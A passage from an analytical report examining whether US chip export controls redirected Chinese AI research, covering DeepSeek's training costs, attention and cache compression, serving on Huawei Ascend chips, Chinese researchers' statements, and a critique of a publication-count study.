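The test covers only the slow links, and DeepSeek may also have had too few chips. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over 2,000. This is their most direct statement that regulation limited the scale of the company's training. A shortage of chips would make every method in the table more attractive, including the old ones. The controls could therefore have sped up the adoption of mixture of experts in China without contributing to its invention.

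But a shortage of money would have the same effect. Zhao and colleagues compare DeepSeek to the French start-up Mistral, describing both as small companies competing with firms that own tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Mistral could buy any Nvidia chip it could afford, and it released a mixture-of-experts model a year before V3.

DeepSeek's frugality also predates the controls. Zhao and colleagues describe V3 as continuing the approach of Fire-Flyer, a cluster of about 10,000 A100s that DeepSeek's parent company began building in 2021. The company saved money by using the plug-in version of the A100, which lacks the full set of fast links, so it was already writing software to cope with slow connections.

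Papers like these are useful evidence of motive when the stated reason matches a property of the chip, as it does for tensor parallelism. They are weaker evidence when the reason would apply equally to an H100, as with the four-server limit. Zhao and colleagues also had reason to emphasise hardware because they were writing for a computer-architecture conference and wanted chipmakers to add features.

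The papers also show that DeepSeek put research time into communication methods beyond those in its finished model. It developed a logarithmic number format to compress the results returning from the experts. The format was accurate enough, but DeepSeek dropped it because encoding and decoding could add 50% to 100% overhead to the exchange. However, this traffic also crosses InfiniBand, so a laboratory with H100s might have tried the same thing.

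Neither paper can show what the same engineers would have done with unrestricted chips. That would require a comparison with a similar team that had H100s, or at least records of when DeepSeek started on each method and what other work it set aside.

### What the $5.6 million covered

V3 became famous largely for its low cost. DeepSeek reports using 2.664 million H800-hours for the main training run, 119,000 to extend the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training, which turns the raw model into a useful assistant. The total of 2.788 million hours equals about eight weeks on 2,048 chips and would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

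The number of operations is also consistent with a cheap training run. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the total is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Zhao and colleagues include attention and count 250 billion operations per token, which raises the total to 3.7 × 10^24.

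Meta reported training Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That works out to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so V3 took about a tenth as much training compute as Llama. DeepSeek reported that V3 outperformed other open models on benchmarks.

Nearly all of that tenfold saving came from using fewer parameters per token through mixture of experts, a technique that predates the controls. Zhao and colleagues report that each H800 averaged 385 to 432 TFLOPS, depending on how one counts attention, or 39% to 44% of its peak speed at 16 bits. Meta reported a similar 38% to 43% for Llama on H100s. DeepSeek's percentages overstate its hardware utilisation, because V3 did most of its multiplications in 8 bits, for which the peak is twice as high. If all of them had been in 8 bits, utilisation would have been only about 20%. The work on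 communication was still valuable, because it let a cluster with slow links run at an ordinary speed.

The comparison overstates DeepSeek's lead because Llama's conventional design took a lot of compute to train by 2024 standards. An American mixture-of-experts model from the same period would be a fairer comparison.

The $5.576 million also leaves out most of the cost of developing V3. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. In one trial of 8-bit training, DeepSeek trained a model with about 21 billion active parameters on roughly a trillion tokens. Training it once in 8 bits and once in 16 would take about 2.5 × 10^23 operations, or 8% of V3's main run. The figure also excludes the training of DeepSeek's R1 series of models, from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

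If the final run made up the same share of R&D compute spending as Denain and Wu found at Z.ai and MiniMax, DeepSeek spent $25 million to $45 million on compute to develop V3. This estimate still excludes salaries.

Buying the hardware would cost far more than renting it for eight weeks. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the network for a cluster of this size costs about $9 million, excluding the chips. The $5.576 million is a fair estimate of the cost of repeating the final run on rented chips, but not of what a new competitor would need to spend.

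### Later models and their stated reasons

Later Chinese flagship models all use mixture of experts, but their developers give different reasons for their designs. The table uses the same rule of six operations per active parameter per token.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
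| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |

DeepSeek used about three times as much compute to train V4-Pro as V3, so its progress came partly from scale. But V4-Pro used only about a quarter of the compute Meta had used to train Llama two years earlier.

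Moonshot's Kimi K2 is an informative comparison with V3 because, according to InfoQ (2025), Moonshot trained it on the same restricted chip, the H800, in servers of eight. Its design closely resembles V3's. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) emphasises a new version of Muon, which is an optimiser, the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments of its parameters. Muon gets more learning out of each token. *Kimi K2* justifies saving tokens on the grounds that high-quality human text is running out, a problem that affects every large developer.

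Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, gave a different explanation at the World Economic Forum in early 2026. She said the company could not simply scale up compute and so had to focus on research and efficiency (Fortune, 2026). Both explanations may be true, since a method that helps a model learn more from each token also saves chip time. But someone who read only the technical report would conclude that Moonshot was short of data.

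DeepSeek made DeepSeek-V3.2 by modifying V3 rather than training a new model from scratch. It added sparse attention through continued training on 943.7 billion tokens, according to the GLM-5 Team's *GLM-5* (2026), about 6% as many as in V3's main run. The change was meant to reduce the computation needed to process long texts, which is useful on any hardware.

Z.ai adopted the same kind of attention for GLM-5 and made other design choices with hardware in mind. It limited the model to 80 layers to reduce communication between experts, a concern on any large cluster. It also changed the number of attention heads, the parallel units that compare each token with earlier ones. According to *GLM-5*, DeepSeek had chosen V3's number to suit the H800's balance of arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, which made it a poor fit for other hardware. This is weak evidence that chip restrictions influenced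 V3's design, because the H800 matches the H100 on both measures and DeepSeek would have had reason to pick the same number on unrestricted chips.

The GLM-5 Team also says it adapted the model to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's Ascend, with changes ranging from low-level code to inference software. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training DeepSeek-V4 models on Ascend chips. Post-training and inference are less demanding than a main training run, so neither example shows that a Chinese company can train a flagship model from scratch on domestic chips.

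Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, is much larger than K2, with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active (*Kimi K3*, 2026). Each token therefore takes about three times as much computation as in K2. In the launch announcement, Moonshot estimates that better design, data and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability (Kimi, 2026). If that is right, Moonshot was increasing both scale and efficiency within months of Zhang's remark.

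Some of K3's features reduce communication between chips. In K3, each layer can draw on the results of much earlier layers, which would normally require chips to exchange a great deal of data. According to *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026), Moonshot reduced this by grouping the layers into blocks and passing on one combined result per block. Moonshot also developed a way to give every chip the same number of tokens, so that none has to wait for a chip with a heavily used expert. The launch announcement describes this method as a way to keep large clusters running fast and does not name the chips Moonshot used.

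According to a report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, Moonshot used Blackwell servers at two Chinese firms and had to connect them across data centres because neither firm had enough. If so, the problem was too few chips in one place rather than slowed links between chips. Training methods that reduce communication between chips would help with either problem.

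DeepSeek-V4 offers a partial check on the reasons DeepSeek gave for V3's design. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company removed the limit on how many servers each token can be sent to and redesigned how it divides the work among chips. It kept mixture of experts, the score corrections that balance the experts' load, and multi-token prediction. The limit was therefore a compromise to reduce communication between servers, which DeepSeek dropped once it could, while it kept the methods that would be useful on any chip. But faster links may not be what allowed DeepSeek to drop the limit, because V4 also has new software that overlaps computation, communication and memory access more completely, which could have made the limit unnecessary even on H800s.

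## Running models with scarce or domestic chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips and used nearly as many to serve V3 and its reasoning version, R1, to the public. According to The Decoder, the two models ran on an average of 1,814 H800s, in about 227 servers of eight, on one day in early 2025. A company short of chips therefore has about as much reason to save them in running models as in training them.

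### Why memory limits the number of users

To generate a token, a model compares the newest token with the earlier ones. In every layer, each attention head needs two lists of numbers for each earlier token: a key, which helps determine how relevant the token is, and a value, which holds the information the head takes from it. The KV cache stores the keys and values so the chip does not have to recompute them. But the chip still has to read them for every new token, which adds to the memory traffic that already limits its speed.

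A chip can read the parameters once for a whole batch of users, but each user has a separate cache, which grows with every token. *FengHuang* (2025), which proposes a new memory system, predicts that this problem will get worse with agents, models that carry out long tasks by using tools and rereading the results.

Mixture of experts makes large batches more important, because different tokens use different experts. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) gives a formula by which a batch of 64 tokens uses about 87% of V3's experts in each layer, if experts are chosen at random. The chips then have to read nearly the whole model, although each expert in use processes only two or three tokens on average. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) concludes that such models need far more simultaneous users than conventional ones for the same economies of scale. The caches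 for that many users fit in memory only if each cache is small.

### Latent attention

V3 has 61 layers with 128 attention heads each, and ordinary attention would use keys and values of 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, the cache for one token would take

2 × 128 × 128 × 61 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.0 megabytes.

DeepSeek instead uses multi-head latent attention, which it introduced with DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. The model learns to compress the keys and values of all the heads into one shared list of 512 numbers, plus 64 numbers that record the token's position. The cache for one token then takes

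(512 + 64) × 61 × 2 bytes ≈ 70 kilobytes,

which is 57 times less. The table shows what this means for a chip with 40 gigabytes free after loading its share of the model, if each user's conversation is 8,192 tokens long. The cache sizes for Llama and Qwen come from Zhao and colleagues.

| Model and type of attention | Cache per token | Cache per user | Users per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 with ordinary attention | 3,998 KB | 32.7 GB | 1 |
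| Llama 3.1 405B, grouped-query | 516 KB | 4.2 GB | 9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, grouped-query | 328 KB | 2.7 GB | 14 |
| V3 with latent attention | 70 KB | 0.6 GB | 69 |

The gain in the first row is misleadingly large, because developers of large models had mostly stopped using ordinary attention by 2024. Llama and Qwen use grouped-query attention, a method from Google researchers in which several heads share a key and a value. Latent attention lets a chip serve about five to eight times as many users as grouped-query attention does in those two models.

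The gain also depends on how the software divides the work. Engineers often split a model's attention heads across chips, which splits an ordinary cache too. The shared list in latent attention cannot be split this way, so every chip needs a full copy. Liu calculates that 16 H20s set up this way could serve only about 70 users with 8,000 tokens each, compared with about 644 if each chip stored only the caches of its own users. But splitting the heads would generate text 2.4 times as fast for a single user. Liu derived these figures from hardware specifications and communication tests, and had not yet checked them against a running model.

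### Reading and storing less of the cache

Latent attention shrinks each entry in the cache, but on its own it still requires the model to read every entry for each new token. In DeepSeek-V3.2, a small component called an indexer scores all the earlier tokens, and the main attention step uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. In a text of 131,072 tokens, that is one in 64. The indexer's work still grows with the length of the text, but it takes much less computation than the attention it replaces.

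DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality from sparse attention. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) compares an experimental version that uses it with the model that version was based on. The two had similar benchmark scores, and users who compared their answers rated them about equally. The experimental version scored four points higher on an independent test with long texts. But sparse attention does not let more users share a chip, as Liu notes, because the chip still has to store every earlier token in case it is selected later.

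DeepSeek-V4 also reduces storage by merging the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one. Some layers then read only the most relevant merged entries, while others merge many more tokens into each entry and read all the entries. The most recent tokens stay uncompressed. For texts of a million tokens, *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per generated token as V3.2 and a cache 10% of the size. V4-Pro generally scores higher than V3.2, but it is also larger, so the scores do not show how much the compression reduced quality. On two tests with million-token texts, V4-Pro did better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and worse than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

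DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash takes this further by letting groups of layers share one cache and storing most of it in 4-bit numbers. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the part of the cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter as much as in V4-Flash. A million tokens would therefore take 0.9 gigabytes, compared with 70 gigabytes in V3's format, which would nearly fill an H800's memory. DeepSeek reports that the 4-bit cache causes only marginal degradation. The company kept the cache for the most recent tokens at 8 bits because rounding affected that part more.

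### Parameters in 8 and 4 bits

Storing parameters in fewer bits also frees memory. V3's 671 billion parameters take up 1,342 gigabytes at 16 bits and 671 at 8. The 8-bit version is slightly too large for a server with eight H800s, which has 640 gigabytes of memory, but it fits in a server with eight H20s, which has 768.

V4 stores each of its experts' parameters in 4 bits. Rounding a finished model this coarsely can damage it, so DeepSeek had V4 compute with rounded parameters during post-training, which let it adapt to the errors. The 4-bit experts take up less memory and are faster to read, but current chips can't calculate with them any faster than with 8-bit ones. DeepSeek also rounded the indexer's scores from 32 bits to 16. This doubled the speed at which V4 selects cache entries, and it still selected 99.7% of the same entries.

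### DeepSeek's serving system

Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* summarises an article in which DeepSeek described how it serves V3 and R1. DeepSeek spreads the models' experts over many servers, so that each expert receives tokens from many users at once. It also splits each batch in two, so that the chips can compute on one half while exchanging data for the other. It uses separate groups of chips to process requests and to generate answers, because processing is mostly arithmetic and generation is mostly reading memory.

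In 24 hours, the system received 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. It reused cached results for 56.3% of the input, typically because users had sent the same text before. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the chips cost $87,072 for the day. If DeepSeek had charged R1's price for every token, it would have taken in $562,027, for a profit of 545% of cost, or 85% of revenue.

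DeepSeek's real margin was much lower. 智东西 (2025), a Chinese technology news site, points out that DeepSeek charged less for V3 than for R1, offered its website and app for free, and gave customers a discount at night. The cost figure also covers only chip rental, not staff, research or training.

The methods work equally well on unrestricted chips. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that an open-source team nearly matched DeepSeek's throughput using similar techniques on 96 H100s. Each server generated 22,300 tokens per second for 2,000-token requests, compared with about 14,800 on each of DeepSeek's H800 servers under real traffic.

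### Why a low price is weak evidence

LMSYS put its own cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged. If DeepSeek's costs were similar, it could have halved its price without any technical progress. DeepSeek's chatbot was free but still used compute. Its night discount reflected low demand, since a token takes the same computation at any hour.

Caching further weakens the connection between price and compute, especially for agents, which resend a long history at each step. In figures DeepSeek published for V4.1-Flash in December 2026, 97.2% of input tokens came from the cache, so the chips processed only about one in 36. A provider can therefore charge very little per input token on average, even if its model needs as much computation per processed token as a competitor's.

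Providers can also cut costs by putting more users in each batch, which slows every answer. A company that is short of chips can even keep prices low and limit how much customers use. Token prices also don't show how much compute went into training the model.

### Moving inference to Huawei's chips

Chinese developers can also use domestic chips when Nvidia chips are scarce. Z.ai adapted GLM-5 to seven Chinese platforms, but the most detailed performance figures are for Huawei's Ascend.

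*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports running DeepSeek-R1 on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each of which processed 5,655 input tokens per second or generated 1,943. The paper emphasises speed relative to each chip's peak arithmetic rate. By that measure, the 910C processed 3.76 input tokens per second per TFLOPS, close to the H800's 3.96. The H800 was still almost 40% faster in absolute terms, at about 7,800 input tokens per second. Two months later, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reported generating 2,400 tokens per second per chip.

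By December 2026, DeepSeek was using Ascend chips for its own customers. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes the release of the software with which the company runs V4.1-Flash on them. The news site 凤凰网 published DeepSeek's figures for the Ascend 950DT in *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026):

- Requests averaged 98,440 tokens, and half of users waited 277 milliseconds or less for the first token of the answer.
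- Each answer then appeared at 137.9 tokens per second. This is the speed for one user, and a chip serves many users at once.
- Each chip processed 26,030 new input tokens per second, or 929,600 including those from the cache.
- Each chip earned about 118 yuan (roughly $17) per hour at off-peak prices.

The 950DT processed 4.6 times as many new input tokens per second as the 910C, mostly because it ran V4.1-Flash, which uses 8 billion parameters for each input token, while the 910C ran R1, which uses 37 billion. At two operations per parameter, both chips performed about 420 trillion operations per second. This estimate leaves out attention, which takes more work on long requests, so the 950DT probably performed somewhat more.

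Getting there took a lot of programming. Inference software relies on kernels, small programs that engineers tune to one type of chip, and most existing kernels are for Nvidia chips. In its V4 report, DeepSeek described testing a kernel that overlaps communication with computation on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, but it released only the Nvidia version at the time. On 30 September 2026, it added Ascend support to six code libraries, according to *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026). These libraries handle tasks including matrix multiplication, attention and communication between experts. The December release also reworked memory management and scheduling.

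Companies without DeepSeek's engineers have a harder time running models on Chinese chips. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) examines the Ascend version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. This version is a separate, fast-changing codebase that replaces large parts of the original and supports only some of the features available on Nvidia chips. American chips can have similar problems. When DeepSeek released V4, it ran very poorly on AMD's chips, and engineers made it more than 100 times faster within 26 days, according to SemiAnalysis.

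### Training on domestic chips is harder

A new chip is easier to use for serving a model than for training one. A provider can run many separate copies of the model, add Ascend servers gradually, and send requests elsewhere if a server fails. A large training run keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks, so one slow or faulty chip can hold up the rest. Training also needs extra kernels for the backward pass, and small numerical errors can build up over many updates.

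DeepSeek's production figures therefore don't show that it could train a flagship model on Ascend chips. 中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), which summarises brokers' research, describes inference on Ascend and training on GPUs. The source is weak, but its account fits the other evidence. Huawei has its own Pangu models, but Shan and Patel argue that it has no frontier laboratory to prove what its chips can do.

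Even so, running models on domestic chips can help with training by freeing up Nvidia chips. DeepSeek served its users in early 2025 with 1,814 H800s, almost as many as it used to train V3. Ascend chips could also take over the text generation that some newer training methods require. How much work can move to Ascend chips depends on how many Huawei can make.

### Which savings the controls explain

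If the controls redirected research on inference, engineers' methods should address the H20's main weakness, slow arithmetic. At 8 bits, the H20 can do about 74 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, compared with about 590 for the H100 and H800. In Liu's example of 64 users on 16 H20s, generating text takes only about 11 operations per byte, well within the H20's capacity. Processing long requests takes far more operations per byte, so the H20 is slow at it. A team with many H20s would therefore have the most reason to reduce the arithmetic needed to process input.

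Latent attention does not fit this pattern, because it saves memory but requires more arithmetic. A chip does about one operation per byte of cache it reads with ordinary attention, and about 240 with V3's latent attention, since all 128 heads work on the same shared list. At 16 bits, the H800 can do about 295 operations per byte read and the H20 only 37. The method suits the H800 and the unrestricted H100 equally well, so the controls do not explain the choice. On an H20 that handles all the heads, arithmetic speed would be the limit, though the smaller cache still helps the chip hold the caches of more users.

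Chip scarcity is a more plausible reason for some later methods. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash runs most input tokens through only half of its layers, which nearly halves the arithmetic, and reusing stored caches avoids much of the rest. But both methods are worthwhile on any chip for agents and long texts, and DeepSeek gives agents and deployment costs as its reasons. The first method builds on YOCO, a 2024 design from researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were all selling cached input at a discount by the end of 2024. OpenAI released models with 4-bit experts in August 2025, before V4. Price competition gives every provider a reason to look for such savings.

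Another possibility is that DeepSeek shrank the cache because Chinese chipmakers were short of high-bandwidth memory. DeepSeek released V2 seven months before the United States restricted that memory in December 2024, which makes this less likely to have been the original motive. The shortage may still have encouraged the later, more extreme compression. Any chip shortage also makes these savings more valuable, as it does in training.

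The work on Huawei's Ascend chips is the strongest evidence that export controls have had an effect. Shan and Patel write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and expect it to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028. A person close to DeepSeek told 凤凰网 that working with domestic chipmakers was one of the company's priorities for 2026, according to *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026). The need to support several kinds of chip has also affected the models. DeepSeek chose a standard 4-bit format for its indexer to support as much hardware as possible, although other formats were more accurate in its tests.

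Some of this might have happened without the controls. Anthropic can buy Nvidia's chips but also runs its models on Amazon's and Google's, and Shan and Patel mention pressure within China to build a fully domestic industry. But DeepSeek probably would not have put so much work into Ascend if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted. That work redirected engineers mainly toward making models run on different chips, rather than making them need less compute. Much of it went into recovering speed on Huawei's hardware that DeepSeek's software already had on Nvidia's.

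## What Chinese researchers say and publish

DeepSeek's engineers explain many design choices in their papers, but they write little about why the company worked on efficiency. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed this in interviews in 2023 and 2024, and researchers at other Chinese laboratories have talked about chips at a conference and with foreign visitors. Some say a shortage of chips changed what they worked on, which supports the claim that the controls redirected research. More say the shortage held them back, though it could have had both effects at the same laboratory.

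### Chips as an obstacle

Liang was bluntest in a July 2024 interview, which the newsletter ChinaTalk translated as *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*. Asked about fundraising, he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He had a hedge fund's backing, but the October 2023 rule had ended legal sales of the H800.

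In the same interview, Liang estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because of weaker model designs and training methods, and that learning less from their data doubled the requirement again, to about four times as much. This fourfold gap is in algorithmic efficiency and is separate from any shortage of chips. Liang described it almost two years after the first controls, so the controls had not yet made Chinese methods more efficient than American ones. A rough estimate from one date cannot show whether the gap would have been wider without them.

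In January 2026, several leading researchers spoke at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) is an abridged translation. Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu (now Z.ai), warned that the gap with the United States "might still be widening". He reasoned that because most American models are closed, China's success with open models makes the gap look smaller than it is. His argument doesn't show that chips caused the gap.

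Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American compute was 10 to 100 times China's and that OpenAI and others invest a huge amount of theirs in research on the next generation of models. At Alibaba, he said, meeting delivery requirements already took up most of the compute. If customers come first, even a modest shortage can hurt research badly. For example, a company that has 10,000 chips and needs 8,000 for customers would lose half of its research chips if its total fell by 1,000, or 10%.

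Lin put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at below 20%, and called even that "already very optimistic", John Liu reported in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. Executives at the summit named limited computing capacity and the export controls as major hurdles, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

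Foreign visitors heard much the same in spring 2026, when a group of writers and researchers from the United States and Britain toured most of China's leading AI labs. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the American institute Ai2, wrote in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* of "desperation for more Nvidia chips". He reported that the shortage was slowing everyone's progress and that they would obviously buy more chips if they could. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, said the shortage of compute was the most immediate obstacle to scale and that the controls were making it worse. The Chinese researchers were astonished when the visitors told them roughly how many GPUs OpenAI has per researcher.

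These accounts are not independent confirmation of each other, because Lambert, Xu and Matthew White made the same trip. White describes travelling with Lambert in *Eight Days in China*. The travellers also drew different lessons from the trip. According to one headline in Xu's list of their articles, compute shortages "are holding back Chinese AI". According to another, American sanctions created their own toughest competitor. That article estimates China's capability per unit of compute.

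The most sweeping statement comes from leaked minutes of a DeepSeek investor meeting in May 2026, though neither Liang nor the company has confirmed them. According to the minutes, which Yicai's Zhang Yushuo saw and reported on in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (2026), Liang attributed every difference in talent, models and applications to computing power. The minutes also state that DeepSeek had compute equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of them delivered in the preceding two months.

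But Liang's longer answers complicate this view. In a transcript of the meeting translated by Momentum Works (2026), a firm that follows Asia's digital economy, he says exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips. He also says the gap in high-quality annotated data, which half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on, was mainly a matter of time. On this account, a chip shortage mostly limits the size of the models DeepSeek can train, and the search for new ideas can continue.

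### Chips as a reason to work differently

Lin also gave the clearest statement that scarcity redirects research. At the summit he asked whether innovation comes from the rich or the poor, and said the rich seem to waste GPUs on training many things that turn out not to be useful. He said the poor have to do "algorithm-infrastructure co-optimization", which the rich have little incentive to do. He meant designing a model together with the software and hardware that run it, as DeepSeek did with V3. This is Hicks's argument, although "poor" covers a lack of money as well as chips.

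In the leaked transcript, Liang makes a similar point about cost, saying that American laboratories never developed the ability to keep costs down "because they don't have to". That is an exaggeration, since OpenAI used 4-bit experts before DeepSeek did.

Lin's other, more concrete example is Alibaba's first small Qwen model, which had 1.8 billion parameters. It began as an internal tool because the team lacked the resources to run every experiment on a model with 7 billion. A colleague persuaded Lin to release it for students who had even less compute, and phone makers then asked for something slightly larger. In this case a shortage influenced what Alibaba published, although Alibaba would probably have trained such a model anyway, because laboratories everywhere test ideas on small models first.

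Xu found that the laboratories protected their research from the shortage. Some told him that they divided their GPUs 3:1:1 between research, pre-training (the main training run) and post-training. Others put about half of their compute into research. Xu thinks they do this because a failed large run is so expensive that it is worth testing ideas thoroughly first.

It is unclear whether this differs from American practice. Denain and Wu estimated that OpenAI, which was not under export controls, also used most of its R&D compute outside final training runs. The 3:1:1 split includes no share for serving customers, so it probably describes only the chips set aside for development. That would make the split consistent with Lin's complaint that delivery used up most of Alibaba's compute.

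In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account by visitors to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society describes the chip shortage as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". The laboratories had reorganised around the shortage, which included spending engineering time on adapting models to Chinese chips. They still relied largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, reached through partners abroad, to train their best models. The controls redirect engineers' work, but an engineer who spends six months moving software to Huawei's chips is not improving the model during that time.

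Scarcity plays little part in Liang's account of latent attention, DeepSeek's best-known invention. He said in the 2024 interview that the idea began when a young researcher reviewed how attention mechanisms had evolved and thought of an alternative. DeepSeek then formed a team, which took months to make it work. Anyone at the company could use the training cluster without approval, which suggests that DeepSeek was not rationing every chip. Liang did say that DeepSeek studied new model designs to get more capability from limited resources, but he was contrasting this with companies that only wanted to build applications and could copy Meta's Llama.

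A year earlier, in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, the journalist Yu Lili (于丽丽, 2023) asked Liang about the cost of large models. He replied that innovation is expensive, inefficient and sometimes wasteful, and that cost and efficiency become critical "when you're poor". So he agreed with Lin that poverty makes people economise, but he did not think it made them inventive. He said that his hedge fund, High-Flyer, had accumulated A100s mainly out of curiosity, and that researchers always want more compute.

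Other speakers explained Chinese efficiency without referring to chip shortages. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said at the summit that once somebody has shown that an approach works, Chinese teams can do it better with very few GPUs. He said China may lack people willing to bet on unproven ideas, which he attributed to culture and the economic and business environment. Lambert likewise describes the Chinese laboratories as ideal fast followers, staffed by students who willingly do unglamorous work. With or without export controls, a follower needs less compute because it can skip experiments that others have already seen fail.

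### What the speakers stood to gain

A chip shortage gives a laboratory a convenient excuse for being behind, and it makes the laboratory's successes look more impressive. How much to discount a statement about the shortage depends on its audience.

In 2024 Liang was not raising money, so he had no investors to impress, though he had an obvious interest in seeing the bans lifted. In May 2026 he was speaking to investors in a funding round of more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). According to the minutes, DeepSeek believed it had achieved results comparable to those of leading American companies with about a twentieth of their compute. Since Liang had put the Chinese disadvantage in 2024 at four times the compute for the same results, that would be an 80-fold improvement relative to the Americans in under two years.

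The two figures almost certainly measure different things. According to the minutes, DeepSeek is also 12 to 18 months behind, and matching a year-old model takes less compute than building the original. Investors would still have liked the larger figure. Fortune (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek's talks about another funding round were in doubt after posts about the transcript spread online, so Liang may not have meant these remarks for the public.

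Tang's pessimism is more believable because the founder of a newly listed company has little commercial reason to announce that he may be falling further behind. Tang had just led Zhipu through its stock-market listing in Hong Kong, as Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) mentions. But Zhipu also sells to state customers, and a widening gap is a good argument for state support.

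Hosts also choose what to show visitors. Xu does not say which laboratories use the 3:1:1 split, so nobody can check it. His group also decided not to ask about smuggled chips. A reader who claimed to work at one of the laboratories wrote in reply to Lambert's article that the rivalry between the laboratories was real and that people may have hidden it from a guest.

The request Graylin heard most often from his hosts in Shanghai was that Washington remove Chinese firms from its sanctions and export-control lists. Several people told him that compute restrictions make AI less safe because labs with few chips cut corners on testing, an argument likely to appeal to an American listener.

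The most useful statements concern matters the speaker dealt with every day and had little reason to distort, such as Lin's remark that customers used up Alibaba's chips. They point mainly to a shortage that slowed research. Evidence that the shortage redirected research is thinner, and much of it consists of general remarks about the rich and the poor. Such remarks would be far easier to test if the speakers named a project and its starting date.

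### Counting papers on efficiency

Publication records don't depend on anyone's memory or motives. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, used them to ask whether Chinese research turned toward efficiency after the controls. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers posted on the preprint server arXiv from 2022 to 2025 for terms in six areas:

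- compressing models, for example by storing parameters in fewer bits
- fine-tuning a model by changing only a few of its parameters
- faster or cheaper inference
- training with less compute
- using less memory
- running models on phones and other small devices

For each topic and quarter, Jin and colleagues subtracted the American count from the Chinese one, then subtracted the same difference for the third quarter of 2022, the last before the controls. The result rose after the controls. They conclude that China's "relative research emphasis" shifted toward saving compute, but they describe the shift's link to the controls as only an association.

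But the measure compares raw counts, so it does not capture emphasis. In the invented cases below, the United States publishes 1,000 AI papers every quarter, 200 of them on efficiency.

| Case | Chinese AI papers | Share on efficiency | Chinese efficiency papers | Measure based on counts | Change in China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter before the controls | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 0 | – |
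| Growth with no shift | 2,000 | 20% | 400 | +200 | none |
| Growth with less emphasis on efficiency | 2,000 | 15% | 300 | +100 | −5 points |
| A shift with no growth | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | +100 | +10 points |

The last two cases give the same result, although Chinese researchers moved in opposite directions. The largest rise comes from the case in which they did not change direction. Growth of this kind is plausible, since Jin and colleagues themselves report that China's AI output rose sharply relative to America's, making China the largest publisher in the field.

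They also count authors rather than papers. An efficiency paper by six people at Chinese institutions adds six to China's count, so larger teams would raise the measure too. This also makes the results look more precise than they are. The confidence intervals would be correct if each author were counted independently, but a six-author paper adds all six at once. If every paper had six authors, the correct intervals would be about two and a half times as wide.

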